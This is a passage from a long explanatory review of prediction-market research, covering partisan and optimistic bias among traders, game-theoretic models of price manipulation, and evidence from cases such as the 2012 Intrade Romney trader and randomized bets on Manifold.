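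Kalshi does not know how its users vote, so Crane and Strumpf inferred it from their zip codes. A trader whose zip code voted 80 percent for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. By this method, among people who made a single trade, Republicans put 6.8 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates than Democrats did. The gap was 6.9 points for people with 2 to 10 trades and 4.5 points for those with 11 to 100. It disappeared among those with more than 100 trades (−0.2 points).

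People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, so Crane and Strumpf conclude that partisan betting did not move the price. They consider theirs the first study to directly confirm the marginal-trader hypothesis in a large election market.

They also found no sign that the male majority had pushed up Trump's price. Among people who had made ten or fewer trades, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did, and among more active traders the difference was too small to detect.

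The 7-point gap greatly understates how partisan casual traders were. Suppose two zip codes had equal numbers of traders, one 60 percent Republican and the other 40 percent, and all of them bet everything on their own party. The true gap between Republicans and Democrats would be 100 points, but counting each trader as 60 or 40 percent Republican, depending on their zip code, would give a gap of only 4. Crane and Strumpf therefore also looked at zip codes where one party won more than 75 percent of the vote. There the gap was 31 points for people with one trade and 37 points for those with 2 to 10. For people with more than 100 trades, it was −2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

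### What the heavy traders were doing

The 93 percent figure understates the importance of casual traders. It counts both purchases and sales, so someone who buys and sells the same contracts all day adds to it each time. Of the $314 million spent buying contracts that favored one party, $115 million, or 37 percent, came from traders with 100 trades or fewer. On the main presidential contracts, their share was 45 percent.

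This matters because the error formula weights traders by how much money they commit, not by how often they trade it. Crane and Strumpf's conclusion still looks broadly right on this basis, because the gap across all traders, weighted by their purchases, was only 0.6 points. But that figure was calculated with the same method that makes large gaps look small.

Many of the heavy traders were also middlemen. Someone who buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 58 cents and 1,000 No contracts at 41 cents pays $990 and gets back $1,000 whoever wins. This trader does not need an opinion about the election, so their bets may have nothing to do with their politics. Among people with more than 100 trades, those who had put at least a tenth of their money on each side supplied about four-fifths of the money. The rest, who mostly backed one side, still had a partisan gap of 4.8 points overall and 20 points in the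 lopsided zip codes.

People who take a side remain partisan even when they trade a lot, though less so than casual traders. A middleman can correct a partisan price by holding more of whichever side is too cheap, but one who only matches buyers with sellers lets orders move the price. Crane and Strumpf show that much of the money on Kalshi was not partisan, which the marginal-trader hypothesis requires, but they do not show anyone pushing the price back after partisans had moved it.

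The share of money on each candidate is also easy to misread, because it depends on the price of the contracts. Trump contracts cost about 57 cents on average, and each one needs somebody on the other side. Even if buyers took equal numbers of both contracts, about 57 percent of the money would go to Trump. The 60 percent that traders put on Republicans is therefore little evidence that people from Democratic areas overcame their politics.

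People who traded only once put 73 percent of their money on Harris. Partisanship can't fully explain this, because single-trade users leaned toward Democrats whether they were counted as Republicans or Democrats. Harris contracts cost about 40 cents, so some people may have preferred the cheaper bet, as in the favorite-longshot bias. Crane and Strumpf think this explanation fits the evidence at least as well as political loyalty. People whose first bet gained value may also have been more likely to trade again, which would leave the single-trade group with many Harris buyers whose bets hadn't gained.

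Finally, the records cover one month of one election on one exchange, Kalshi, which supplied the data and benefits from the conclusion. Kalshi's price also closely followed Polymarket's, and nobody has comparable data about Polymarket's traders, including the one who bet more than 30 million dollars on Trump. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that their data cannot show where the price was first set. If it was set on Polymarket, the politics of Kalshi's users would have had little effect on it.

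### PredictIt, and the scores for 2024

PredictIt allows a more direct test because its records include the party registration of some traders. In its 2016 market on Trump against Hillary Clinton, registered Republicans put 58 percent of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36 percent. Crane and Strumpf argue that this 22-point gap was larger than Kalshi's because PredictIt capped each trader at 850 dollars per contract, so no profit-seeker could outweigh the partisans.

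The cap may matter, but the comparison doesn't show that it does. A gap measured between traders whose party is known will be larger than one inferred from zip codes, even if traders on the two sites are equally partisan. In Kalshi's most lopsided zip codes, casual traders had a larger gap than PredictIt's users did. The PredictIt figures also come from only 239 traders registered with a major party, out of 962 in the market.

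One PredictIt result is an exception to supporters' reluctance to hedge. People who had donated to Clinton put 31 percentage points more of their shares on Trump than otherwise similar traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance against her defeat. It could also reflect a few large bets, since the calculation gives more weight to people who bought more shares.

Crane and Strumpf also scored forecasters on the 2024 elections. The table gives average daily Brier scores from October 7 to election day, except for the House, where scores start on October 31, when the contracts opened. A dash means the forecaster did not cover all the contests in that column.

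| Forecaster | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
| Betfair (British exchange) | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| British bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| *The Economist* | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
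| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

Every market beat every model on the presidency, but that doesn't show whether the markets were biased toward Trump. Because he won, the forecasters who gave him the highest chances got the best scores. Someone who gave him a 57 percent chance every day would have scored 0.185, the same as Kalshi, while someone who always said 50 percent would have scored a worse 0.25. A market that overrated Trump out of loyalty would have scored just as well. The battleground states add little evidence, because Trump won all seven. In the Senate races, where results were more varied, Kalshi was barely ahead of FiveThirtyEight.

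Kalshi forecast the House races worse than FiveThirtyEight, which had the better score in 20 of the 24 districts. Someone who had bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents per dollar. The 24 contracts together attracted only $236,000, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. The small potential profit may explain Kalshi's poor forecasts, although Crane and Strumpf accept that, with six days of data, they cannot rule out a bad week.

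Many elections, won by different parties, provide a better test of whether markets favor one party. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study in which Eric Zitzewitz examined election betting from 1880 to 2025 and found no evidence that either left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced. The study has no data on individual traders, so it can't show whether partisans' bets canceled out or other traders offset them.

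New York's old betting markets also had unusual traders and accurate prices. Crane and Strumpf traced 80 people whom newspapers had named as bettors on the 1900 election. All were men, and 44 percent were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6 percent of the city's men. The favorite in these markets won all but one presidential election from 1884 to 1940.

### Large and small buyers on Polymarket

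If partisanship fades as the stakes rise, large Trump buyers and large Harris buyers should behave more alike than small ones do. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026) tested this on Polymarket in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*. Among accounts that had bet on only one of the two candidates in September 2024, they compared the top 5 percent of buyers, who had spent at least 2,788 dollars, with the bottom 5 percent, who had spent no more than 1.09 dollars. They then looked at what else these accounts traded in October, across 22 subjects such as sports and cryptocurrency.

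Large Trump buyers and large Harris buyers divided their trading among subjects more similarly than small Trump buyers and small Harris buyers did. This was true on all six of the study's measures, and the difference was statistically significant on four. The other two measures give more weight to accounts that traded more money.

The study provides very little evidence about political bias. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues did not examine whether either group had paid too much for its candidate or made accurate forecasts. Two people who both bet on football and cryptocurrency can still each be far too confident about the election. Buying a Trump contract does not prove that someone wanted Trump to win, and one person can have several accounts. The researchers had expected small traders to be more influenced by politics, but they say their results cannot show that.

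### When everyone leans the same way

Supporters of rival candidates can bet against each other, but employees who bet on their own company's success have no opposing group of supporters. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company, and in 2015 reported that the most notable flaw was excessive optimism at Google. More experienced traders and those with better records bet against the errors, which generally shrank over time. The markets still beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts. This is what the marginal-trader hypothesis predicts, although the correction was gradual and incomplete.

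Optimism can also spread through a market. Traders treat other people's bets as evidence, so they can mistake someone who buys out of hope for someone who knows good news. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (2009) found in two laboratory experiments that participants made this mistake, and that trading made wishful thinking worse.

The largest study of one-sided hopes, *Crowds Believe in You*, examined 6,150 Manifold markets that 1,660 people opened on their own personal goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday. Other people bet on whether they would succeed. The final prices implied that 49.4 percent of the outcomes would happen, but only 45.0 percent did. The error was 4.4 points overall and 9.4 points in markets with final prices between 20 and 80 percent. In a comparison group of markets on outside events, prices were too high by only 0.9 points.

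The people who set the goals were not the main source of the error. The overpricing was even greater in markets where they never traded. Almost all the markets opened at Manifold's default of 50 percent. On the first day, other users pushed prices on outside events down by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices on people's goals by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of the goals succeeded.

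Perhaps the bettors wanted these people to succeed. In 294 markets about outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, the overpricing was only 0.5 points. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because such misfortunes are fairly rare and someone who only wanted to forecast accurately would also have bet against them. If sympathy were the cause, friends should also be more biased than strangers, but people who had interacted with the person before picked the winning side about as often as strangers did. Strangers also made two-thirds of the Yes purchases by users other than that person.

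The other explanation is that bettors could see the goal but not how the work was going. Trades by the person pursuing the goal accounted for 38 percent of the movement toward the correct answer, and almost half of that came on the last day. In markets on outside events, the creators' trades accounted for 9 percent. The difference could reflect people's knowledge of their own progress, but they can also make their goals happen, and they usually decide how the market resolves.

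Ignorance explains why prices were poor predictors of which goals would succeed, but not why they were too high. A bettor who knew nothing about a person could still learn that fewer than half of these goals succeed and bet accordingly. The bettors must also have taken stated goals too seriously, wanted them to succeed, or not bothered to move the price from its default. The study does not show which of these explanations is right. Finding out would require an experiment that gives bettors the same information but varies how much they care about the person.

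Goals priced at 50 percent succeeded only about 39 percent of the time, so betting against them would in theory have returned 22 percent on average. But the median market had only nine bettors besides the person who set the goal, and the winnings were play money. Anyone who bet against a goal also risked trading with the person who set it, the only one who knew how it was going. Among users who bet on both personal goals and outside events, betting No on goals did not earn detectably more than betting No on events at the same price.

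Subtracting the average optimism from prices does not help much either. A correction based on markets from before 2025 improved the Brier score of later markets by 1.5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The correction can lower prices by the right amount on average, but it lowers two 50 percent prices equally, even when only one of the two people will finish their thesis.

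## What does theory say about a trader who wants to move the price?

Unlike a supporter who overpays out of loyalty and moves the price by accident, a manipulator moves it on purpose and accepts losses to do so. An oil company, for example, might want a market on climate change to look reassuring. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that such traders can make a market more accurate, but other theorists have shown that the mere suspicion that a manipulator is present can destroy information. The mathematics is sound on both sides, and the conclusions differ because the assumptions do.

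### Kyle's market

Hanson and Oprea started from the model in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), which studies how private information gets into prices. In the model, an informed trader knows what a contract is worth, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers take the other side of every order, but they see only the total, so they cannot tell who is buying. They set the price equal to the contract's expected value given that total, so their average profit is zero.

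The model assumes that values follow a bell curve, which suits an index contract that pays one cent for each percentage point of the vote a party wins. Suppose everyone except the informed trader expects the party to win 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts.

Let v be the contract's true value, p₀ the starting price and x the informed trader's order. If the market makers raise the price by λ cents for each contract in the total, the informed trader's expected profit is

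(v − p₀ − λx)x

A bigger order earns money on more contracts but pushes the price against the trader. The best compromise is

x = (v − p₀)/(2λ)

This order moves the price by λx, which is half of v − p₀. On average, then, the price goes exactly halfway to the truth. The market makers know that the informed trader will behave like this, and the value of λ that makes their price correct on average is

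λ = S/(2N)

where S is the standard deviation of the contract's value and N that of the noise traders' order. In the example, λ is 4/2,000, or 0.002 cents. If the party is going to win 54 percent, the informed trader buys 1,000 contracts, the price rises to 52 cents on average, and the trader makes 2 cents on each contract, or 20 dollars. The noise traders lose what the informed trader gains.

Now suppose there is twice as much noise. The market makers move the price half as much for each contract ordered, so the informed trader buys 2,000 contracts. The price still rises to 52 cents on average, but the trader's profit doubles to 40 dollars. The extra noise makes the information more valuable and leaves the price just as informative as before.

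Kyle also studied a market with many rounds of trading. The informed trader reveals the information gradually through his trades, and if trading is continuous, the price reflects all of it by the end.

### Adding a manipulator

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants to make a profit but also wants the price to be near a target, T. This trader suffers a penalty of k(p − T)², where p is the price. The other traders are unsure what the target is. Hanson and Oprea found that the average target has no effect on prices, and that more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

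Kyle's single round of trading is enough to show why. Assume that the manipulator knows nothing special about the vote, and let T̄ be the average target that others expect. If the market makers subtract the order they expect from the manipulator, the manipulator's best order has two parts:

Expected part = 2k(T̄ − p₀)

Surprise = k(T − T̄)/(1 + kλ)

Suppose the market makers are sure that the manipulator will buy 500 contracts. When they receive a total order of 1,500, they subtract 500 and set the price at 52 cents, as they would for an order of 1,000 in a market without a manipulator.

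The manipulator has to keep buying just to leave the price where it would have been anyway. If the manipulator bought nothing, the total would be 500 contracts smaller than the market makers expected. They would take this as bad news about the party and lower the price by a cent.

The unexpected part of the manipulator's order does move the price. Suppose the market makers still expect an order of 500 contracts, but with a standard deviation of 750. Combined with the noise traders' standard deviation of 1,000, this gives the uninformative orders a standard deviation of √(1,000² + 750²), or 1,250 contracts, and λ falls to 0.0016 cents per contract. A manipulator who wants an unusually high price and buys 1,250 contracts raises it by 1.2 cents. One who is less keen than expected and sells 250 lowers it by 1.2 cents. These errors cancel on average.

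The price is still only as informative as before, since it goes halfway to the truth with or without the manipulator. But the informed trader's expected profit has risen from 20 to 25 dollars, which can lead to more research. Suppose the information comes from a private poll that costs 22 dollars, and everybody knows whether someone has paid for it. Without the manipulator, the poll would lose money, so nobody would commission it, and the price would stay at 50 cents with a typical error of 4 points. With the manipulator, someone would commission the poll, and the typical error would fall to 2.8 points. If the poll cost 15 dollars, someone would pay for it even without the manipulator, and if it cost 30, nobody would pay for it even with the manipulator. In both cases, the manipulator would make no difference to accuracy.

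In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, extra noise makes prices less accurate because the informed traders are risk-averse, but it also attracts just enough research to restore the lost accuracy. Kyle's informed trader is risk-neutral and responds to extra noise by trading more.

Hanson's *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, distinguishes the effect of a particular trade from the effect of traders knowing that manipulators may be present. Buying contracts raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. But averaged over a manipulator's possible goals, the presence of manipulators improves the forecast, because other traders expect to profit from betting against them. A commenter asked why suspicion of manipulation doesn't also stop a real insider from moving the price. In Kyle's model, it partly does. An unexpected order for 1,000 contracts raises the price by 1.6 cents whether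 it comes from an insider or a manipulator. However, the insider's orders always push the price toward the truth, so over many markets they make it more accurate, while the manipulator's unexpected orders cancel out.

### What this result needs

The other traders must have a good idea of what manipulators usually do. Huang and Shoham (2014) object in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that Hanson and Oprea make the mean and variance of the target common knowledge, so it is hardly surprising that traders can offset the average manipulation. If the market makers in the last example expect manipulators to buy 500 contracts on average, but they actually buy 1,500, the price will average 1.6 cents too high.

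Traders also need enough money to act on what they know. Kyle's market makers always have enough, but real traders can run out, as the skeptics did in the earlier example of loyal supporters. The price then rises even though everyone knows why. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in the laboratory that well-funded manipulators who care only about the price can ruin a forecast.

Having the money is not enough if traders are afraid to risk it. An early version of the theory, Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), openly assumed risk-neutral traders. Bayesian Investor's *Manipulating Futures Markets* (2004) called Hanson's argument unconvincing for that reason. A reply defends the assumption for thin markets, where people bet far less than they own. The assumption is reasonable for a market with a few thousand dollars in it, but less so for a presidential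 contract that attracts hundreds of millions.

Kyle noted that extra noise would no longer be harmless if the informed trader were risk-averse. Suppose the trader dislikes variation in profits just enough that the price goes 40 percent of the way to the truth instead of 50. Solving Kyle's model for this trader shows that doubling the noise reduces the figure to 34 percent, and ten times as much noise reduces it to 17 percent. A manipulator who added that much noise would improve the forecast only by attracting a lot of new research.

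### When the manipulator knows something

Hanson and Oprea's manipulator has no information to add to the market, but people with a stake in a forecast are often the best informed about it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that makes flu vaccine. If a health agency uses a prediction market to decide how much vaccine to buy, the company gains from a high price, and it may also know a lot about flu.

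Their model has two risk-neutral traders and an automated market maker that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule. The company trades once, then a doctor trades once, and the market closes. The company also has an outside incentive, a payment that rises with the final price. Each trader has seen either strong or weak evidence that flu will be widespread. The table shows the chance of widespread flu in their main example.

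| | Doctor has strong evidence | Doctor has weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company has strong evidence | 100% | 10% |
| Company has weak evidence | 90% | 0% |

The doctor has strong evidence 60 percent of the time, whatever the company has seen. Before the doctor trades, the company therefore puts the chance at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 percent if its evidence is strong, and at 0.6 × 90 = 54 percent if it is weak. The market's b is 100, and each cent on the final price is worth 1 dollar to the company. (Chen and colleagues use b = 1 and a proportionally smaller payment, which gives the same results.)

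Suppose the doctor expects the company to be honest. A company with weak evidence should move the price to 54 cents. If it moves the price to 64 instead, its expected loss in the market is

100 × [0.54 × ln(0.54/0.64) + 0.46 × ln(0.46/0.36)] = 2.10 dollars

The doctor then believes that the company has strong evidence, and sets the final price at 100 cents instead of 90, or at 10 instead of 0. Either way the company gains 10 dollars outside the market, so it will lie. But the doctor can work this out, and should not assume that a price of 64 cents means the company has strong evidence.

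A company with strong evidence can still prove that its evidence is strong by overpaying. If it moves the price to 74.7 cents, its expected loss is 2.80 dollars. A company with weak evidence would lose 10 dollars by doing the same, which is all it could gain from being believed. Overpaying costs the company with strong evidence less because its contracts are more likely to pay out. The doctor therefore concludes from a price of 74.7 cents that the company's evidence is strong, and corrects the price to 100 or 10 cents depending on the doctor's own evidence. A company with weak evidence can do no better than to move the price to 54 cents. The final price then reflects everything both traders know.

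Chen and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers get degrees to prove their ability because studying is easier for them. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because people with different information act differently. The company loses the 2.80 dollars to the doctor, who earns them by correcting the price, and gets only the trust it would have had with no stake in the forecast.

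### When proof fails

There is no guarantee that the traders will reach this equilibrium. In another one, the company always moves the price to 64 cents, and the doctor learns nothing from it. In the example the company has strong evidence 90 percent of the time, so the doctor assumes that it probably does and sets the final price at 99 or 9 cents. If the company's evidence is actually weak, these prices are 9 cents too high. Outcomes like this, in which people with different information act alike, are pooling equilibria. (The name is unfortunate here, because they prevent information pooling.)

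Chen and colleagues argue that separating equilibria are more natural and desirable than many others. They show, for instance, that under certain conditions the company itself does better by proving its honesty. Their own example does not meet those conditions, and the company in it would prefer a doctor who does not demand proof. If it always moves the price to 64 cents instead of proving its honesty, it is 1.80 dollars better off on average when its evidence is strong, because it avoids the cost of the proof, and 6.90 dollars better off when its evidence is weak.

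Sometimes proof is impossible. Let Y_H be the highest price to which a company with strong evidence would move the market in order to be believed, and Y_T the highest for a company with weak evidence. In the example they are 82.7 and 74.7 cents. Chen and colleagues prove that a separating equilibrium exists if and only if

Y_H ≥ Y_T

This always holds when the two traders' evidence is independent, as it is in the flu example. It can fail when the evidence is related. Chen and colleagues describe a case where flu is nearly certain if both traders have strong evidence and very unlikely otherwise, but the two rarely have the same kind of evidence. A company with weak evidence then knows that the doctor's is probably strong, so one lie could raise the final price from about 2 cents to 100. A company with strong evidence expects the doctor's to be weak, so it has little to gain from being believed.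 If each of the four rare combinations has a 1 percent chance, a company with strong evidence would push the price no higher than 12 cents to be believed, while a company with weak evidence would go as high as 66, so it could afford to imitate any honest trade.

A more common problem is that other traders don't know whether the company has a stake at all. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company gets the outside payment, and only the company knows whether it does. Without the payment, a company with strong evidence has no reason to overpay, so it moves the price to exactly 64 cents. A company with weak evidence that does get the payment can copy that trade for $2.10. Chen and colleagues prove that if the payment is large enough, there is no equilibrium in which other traders can always tell these two cases apart.

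In one possible equilibrium, every company with a stake moves the price to 64 cents. The doctor calculates that about 5 percent of the companies that do this have weak evidence, and sets the final price at 99.5 or 9.5 cents. A company that lied raises the forecast by 9.5 cents. The doctor's doubts also leave the forecasts for honest companies with strong evidence half a cent too low. The total damage is small in this example only because companies rarely have weak evidence.

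The size of the incentive matters because lying costs 2.10 dollars. If each cent on the final price were worth less than 21 cents to the company, instead of a dollar, lying would lose money and the company would be honest. The operator could also make lying unprofitable by putting more money into the market. With b at 500, copying a company with strong evidence would cost 10.50 dollars, more than the 10 dollars it can bring in, but the operator's maximum loss would rise from 69 to 347 dollars.

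The outside incentive can also come from another market. According to Chen and colleagues, Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami studied a trader who bets in one market, waits for someone else to trade, and then bets in a second market on a related event. Suppose both markets concern the same event, both open at 50 cents, and the trader believes the event is 70 percent likely. Pushing the first price down to 30 cents loses 25.66 dollars on average if b is 100. If this fools someone into lowering the second price to 30 cents, raising it to 70 earns 33.89 dollars on average. The total, 8.23 dollars, is what the trader would have made by betting honestly in the first market. If the second market has twice as much money behind it, deception earns 42 dollars, so even a trader who wants only money has a reason to make the first forecast worse.

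### A manipulator who ignores losses

Chen and colleagues' company weighs its losses against its gains, but Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who does not care about losses. Their example is an assistant professor, soon up for tenure, who wants a contract on the citations of his own paper to trade as close to a dollar as possible. He has no private information but can pass for someone who does. He trades before an honest trader, and the result depends on what the honest trader suspects.

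If she knows he is the author, she ignores his trade and sets the price by her own evidence. If it has not occurred to her that he might be, he pretends to have the best possible news, and she believes him. The case is harder when she thinks he may be the author.

Suppose the paper has a 50 percent chance of reaching 100 citations, and the honest trader has no evidence of her own. The person who trades first has a 20 percent chance of being the author and is otherwise an honest expert. Experts have a 2 percent chance of finding evidence that justifies a price of 95 cents and a 30 percent chance of finding evidence that justifies 80 cents. The rest of the time, their evidence is unfavorable.

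If the author always moved the price to 95 cents, that price would come from him far more often than from an expert, so the honest trader would bring it down to 53. He could do better by moving it to 80, which is more believable because experts often find evidence for that price. But if he always chose 80, a price of 95 would become fully believable, and he would gain by switching to it. In equilibrium, he chooses 95 about one time in eight and 80 the rest of the time, and the honest trader moves the price to 67 in both cases. Huang and Shoham prove that the manipulator always randomizes among the highest believable prices in this way.

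The price is still calibrated but less informative, because experts with evidence for 80 and experts with evidence for 95 also end up at 67.

Huang and Shoham suggest limiting how far each trade can move the price. A manipulator pretending to have extreme news then needs more turns than honest traders to finish, so the operator can stop the market when only one trader still wants to move the price by the maximum allowed. In their simulations with two to four traders, this reduced the error by up to 90%. It helped least when honest traders also had very good news, because they then looked like manipulators. The simulations assume that honest traders think only about their current trade and don't know that manipulators exist.

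### Why the theories disagree

Uncertainty about a manipulator makes orders harder to interpret in both models. It can improve forecasts in Hanson and Oprea's model but makes them worse in Chen and colleagues' model. The table shows the relevant differences between the two.

| | Hanson and Oprea | Chen and colleagues | Huang and Shoham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the manipulator have private information? | No | Yes | No, but others may think so |
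| Does the manipulator care about trading losses? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can other traders do more research? | Yes | No | No |
| Can others see who made each trade? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who pays informed traders? | Noise traders and the manipulator | The operator and sometimes the company | The operator and the manipulator |

The most important difference is whether other traders can replace the information that is lost when people distrust a trade. When Hanson and Oprea's market makers discount a manipulator's order, they lose no useful information, and the manipulator's losses pay someone else to investigate. When the doctor discounts the company's trade, the doctor loses some of the company's evidence and cannot find it elsewhere, however profitable that would be.

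Hiding traders' identities may do little harm when manipulators know nothing, but it prevents well-informed people with a stake in the forecast from earning trust. In Chen and colleagues' model, the company can prove its honesty because the doctor knows who made the expensive trade and what the company has to gain. In Kyle's market, nobody could tell such a trade from random trading.

Finally, the theorists judge manipulated markets by different standards. Hanson and Oprea ask whether a market is more accurate with a manipulator than without one. Chen and colleagues ask whether the price reflects everything that traders know. In the example of the private poll, the manipulator reduced the typical error from 4 points to 2.8, but the price went only halfway to what the poll had found. This is a success by Hanson and Oprea's standard, but a loss of information by Chen and colleagues'.

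A campaign with its own private polls is in much the same position as the vaccine company. If outsiders can commission equally accurate polls, the profit from trading against the campaign's attempts to raise the price may pay for them. Otherwise, they will have trouble telling whether the campaign is buying because its polls are favorable or because it wants people to think they are.

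## What has happened when people tried to move prices?

More than a century ago, politicians in New York bet on themselves to make their chances look better. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied such attempts and concluded that "in almost every speculative attack, prices experienced measurable initial changes," but soon returned close to their earlier levels. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) quote this conclusion in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* and add other cases. Candidates in Australia bet on themselves without success. An attempt to move prices in markets on Berlin's 1999 state elections worked only briefly.

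Rasooly and Rozzi point out that cases like these are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the price would have done without the manipulator. If a candidate's friends push a price from 40 to 45 cents on Monday and it is back at 40 on Wednesday, other traders may have corrected it, or Tuesday's news may have been bad for the candidate. A brief effect may also be all a manipulator needs. Someone who hopes to raise turnout, for example, only has to hold the price up until the polls close.

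### The Romney trader of 2012

One trader on Intrade may have tried to move prices during the presidential election between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined all 287,000 transactions in Intrade's market on the election. One of the 6,300 anonymous accounts, which they call Trader B, only ever bet on Romney to win or Obama to lose. It was on one side of 27 percent of the contracts traded on the two men (2.06 million of 7.6 million). It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over the campaign and a third of it in the last two weeks. Trader B lost $6.9 million when Obama won. The next largest loss was about $150,000.

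The trader left very large offers in the order book. Intrade's contracts paid 10 dollars, and the exchange quoted prices as a percentage of that. On the afternoon of election day, there were offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices from 28 to 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. People who heard good news for Obama could still buy at 70, but the price could not rise above 71 until they had bought all the contracts on offer. At 7:30 that evening, more than 15,000 Obama contracts were for sale at about 70. Buying them all would have taken over 100,000 dollars, and nobody could move new money onto the exchange at short notice.

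A trader who wants a profit rarely leaves such large offers standing while results are coming in, because anyone who hears the news first can take advantage of them. The British exchange Betfair listed almost identical contracts, which allows a comparison that the older cases lack. Obama's price rose on Betfair during the evening but hardly moved on Intrade, despite heavy trading there. Trader B spent more than 375,000 dollars to hold the Intrade price down in the 90 minutes after 7:30. At 9 o'clock, when Colorado's polls closed and no swing state was still voting, the trader withdrew and Intrade's price quickly rose to match Betfair's. About an hour later the trader returned, this time supporting Romney at a much lower price, and the prices on the two exchanges diverged again.

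The trader almost certainly moved the price, but the motive is less clear. The trader may have thought Romney was too cheap. If so, Betfair was the better place to buy, because for the last few months of the campaign Romney's price was lower there and Obama's was 5 to 10 points higher. But Betfair was costly and awkward to use, especially for Americans, so Rothschild and Sethi do not rule this explanation out.

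The trader could also have been insuring other investments. On election day in 2004, share prices rose and fell with George W. Bush's chances, so someone who had bet against the stock market might have wanted to gain from a Republican victory. By 2012 this link seems to have disappeared. During the first debate, which went badly for Obama, his price fell from 71 to about 65, but futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares fell slightly instead of rising. Backing Romney would therefore have been poor insurance, and pushing up his price would have been a poor way to lift the stock market. But a trader who relied on the pattern from 2004 might have tried either anyway, or might have had shares in particular companies in mind.

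Rothschild and Sethi think a political motive is more plausible. A respectable price for Romney might have kept his donors giving and his supporters voting, and $6.9 million is small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on that year's presidential race. The trader's withdrawal at 9 o'clock fits this explanation, but the return an hour later fits less well, because voting had ended in every swing state by then. If the aim was political, Rothschild and Sethi doubt it succeeded, because people were already discussing possible manipulation before the election and anyone could compare the price with Betfair's.

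The episode fits poorly with the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that unbiased traders who post offers near the market price keep it accurate. Rothschild and Sethi report that most people who sold Romney contracts or bought Obama contracts on Intrade did so by accepting Trader B's offers. Others profited from Trader B's losses, as Hanson and Oprea's model predicts. The most successful account in the market risked $2.1 million, almost always in Obama's favor, and made $867,000. But the bets against Trader B were not enough to bring Intrade's price into line with Betfair's.

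### Bets that researchers placed themselves

Researchers can avoid these uncertainties by placing the bets themselves and choosing at random where to place them. In a 1998 study, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and canceled the bets about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

Racetracks put all the bets on a race into one pool, and the odds depend on each horse's share of it. If bettors have put 2,000 of 10,000 dollars on a horse, the odds imply a 20 percent chance of winning. Another 1,000 dollars raises that to 27 percent, and canceling that bet brings it back to 20 percent unless other bettors have reacted in the meantime. Camerer's result therefore suggests that other bettors did not, on balance, follow him. It is much weaker evidence that they would have corrected the odds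 if he had left his money in the pool.

Rhode and Strumpf experimented in real prediction markets, making 15 bets in two linked Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election, and again found no lasting effect. Fifteen bets are enough to detect a large effect that lasts for hours, but not to tell whether a shift of two or three points survives for a month, because campaign news will move the price by more than that.

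### Five points on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi had enough markets to detect small, lasting effects. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they experimented on 817 Manifold markets on subjects from artificial intelligence to the Oscars. In about a third, chosen at random, they bought Yes shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In another third they bought No shares until it fell by 5 points, and they left the rest alone. News should affect all three groups equally on average, so any remaining difference between the Yes and No markets must come from the bets.

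| Time since the bets | Gap between Yes and No markets | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Two months after a single bet, the average price was still almost 3 points from where it would otherwise have been. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero. Most of the recovery in the first month came in the first week. After that week, 4.4 of the 5 points remained in the Yes markets and 3.1 in the No markets, so upward pushes may have lasted better than downward ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

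Traders can leave part of a price error in place even when they know it is there. Suppose 11 traders with logarithmic utility each have 100 units of Manifold's currency and think an event is 50 percent likely. The automated market maker holds 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares. A manipulator spends about 106 units and raises the price from 50 to 55 percent. At that price, each trader would like to hold about 20 No shares. But as they buy, the price falls and the bet becomes less attractive. They stop at about 52.4 percent, when each has about 10 No shares and does not want to risk more, so they undo only about half of the manipulation.

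Rasooly and Rozzi simulated many versions of this market. When traders' beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, 11 traders undid 40 percent of the push, while 61 traders undid 82 percent because they had more money in total. The result also depends on how much traders treat the new price as evidence. If they move their own beliefs all the way to it, they undo none of the push.

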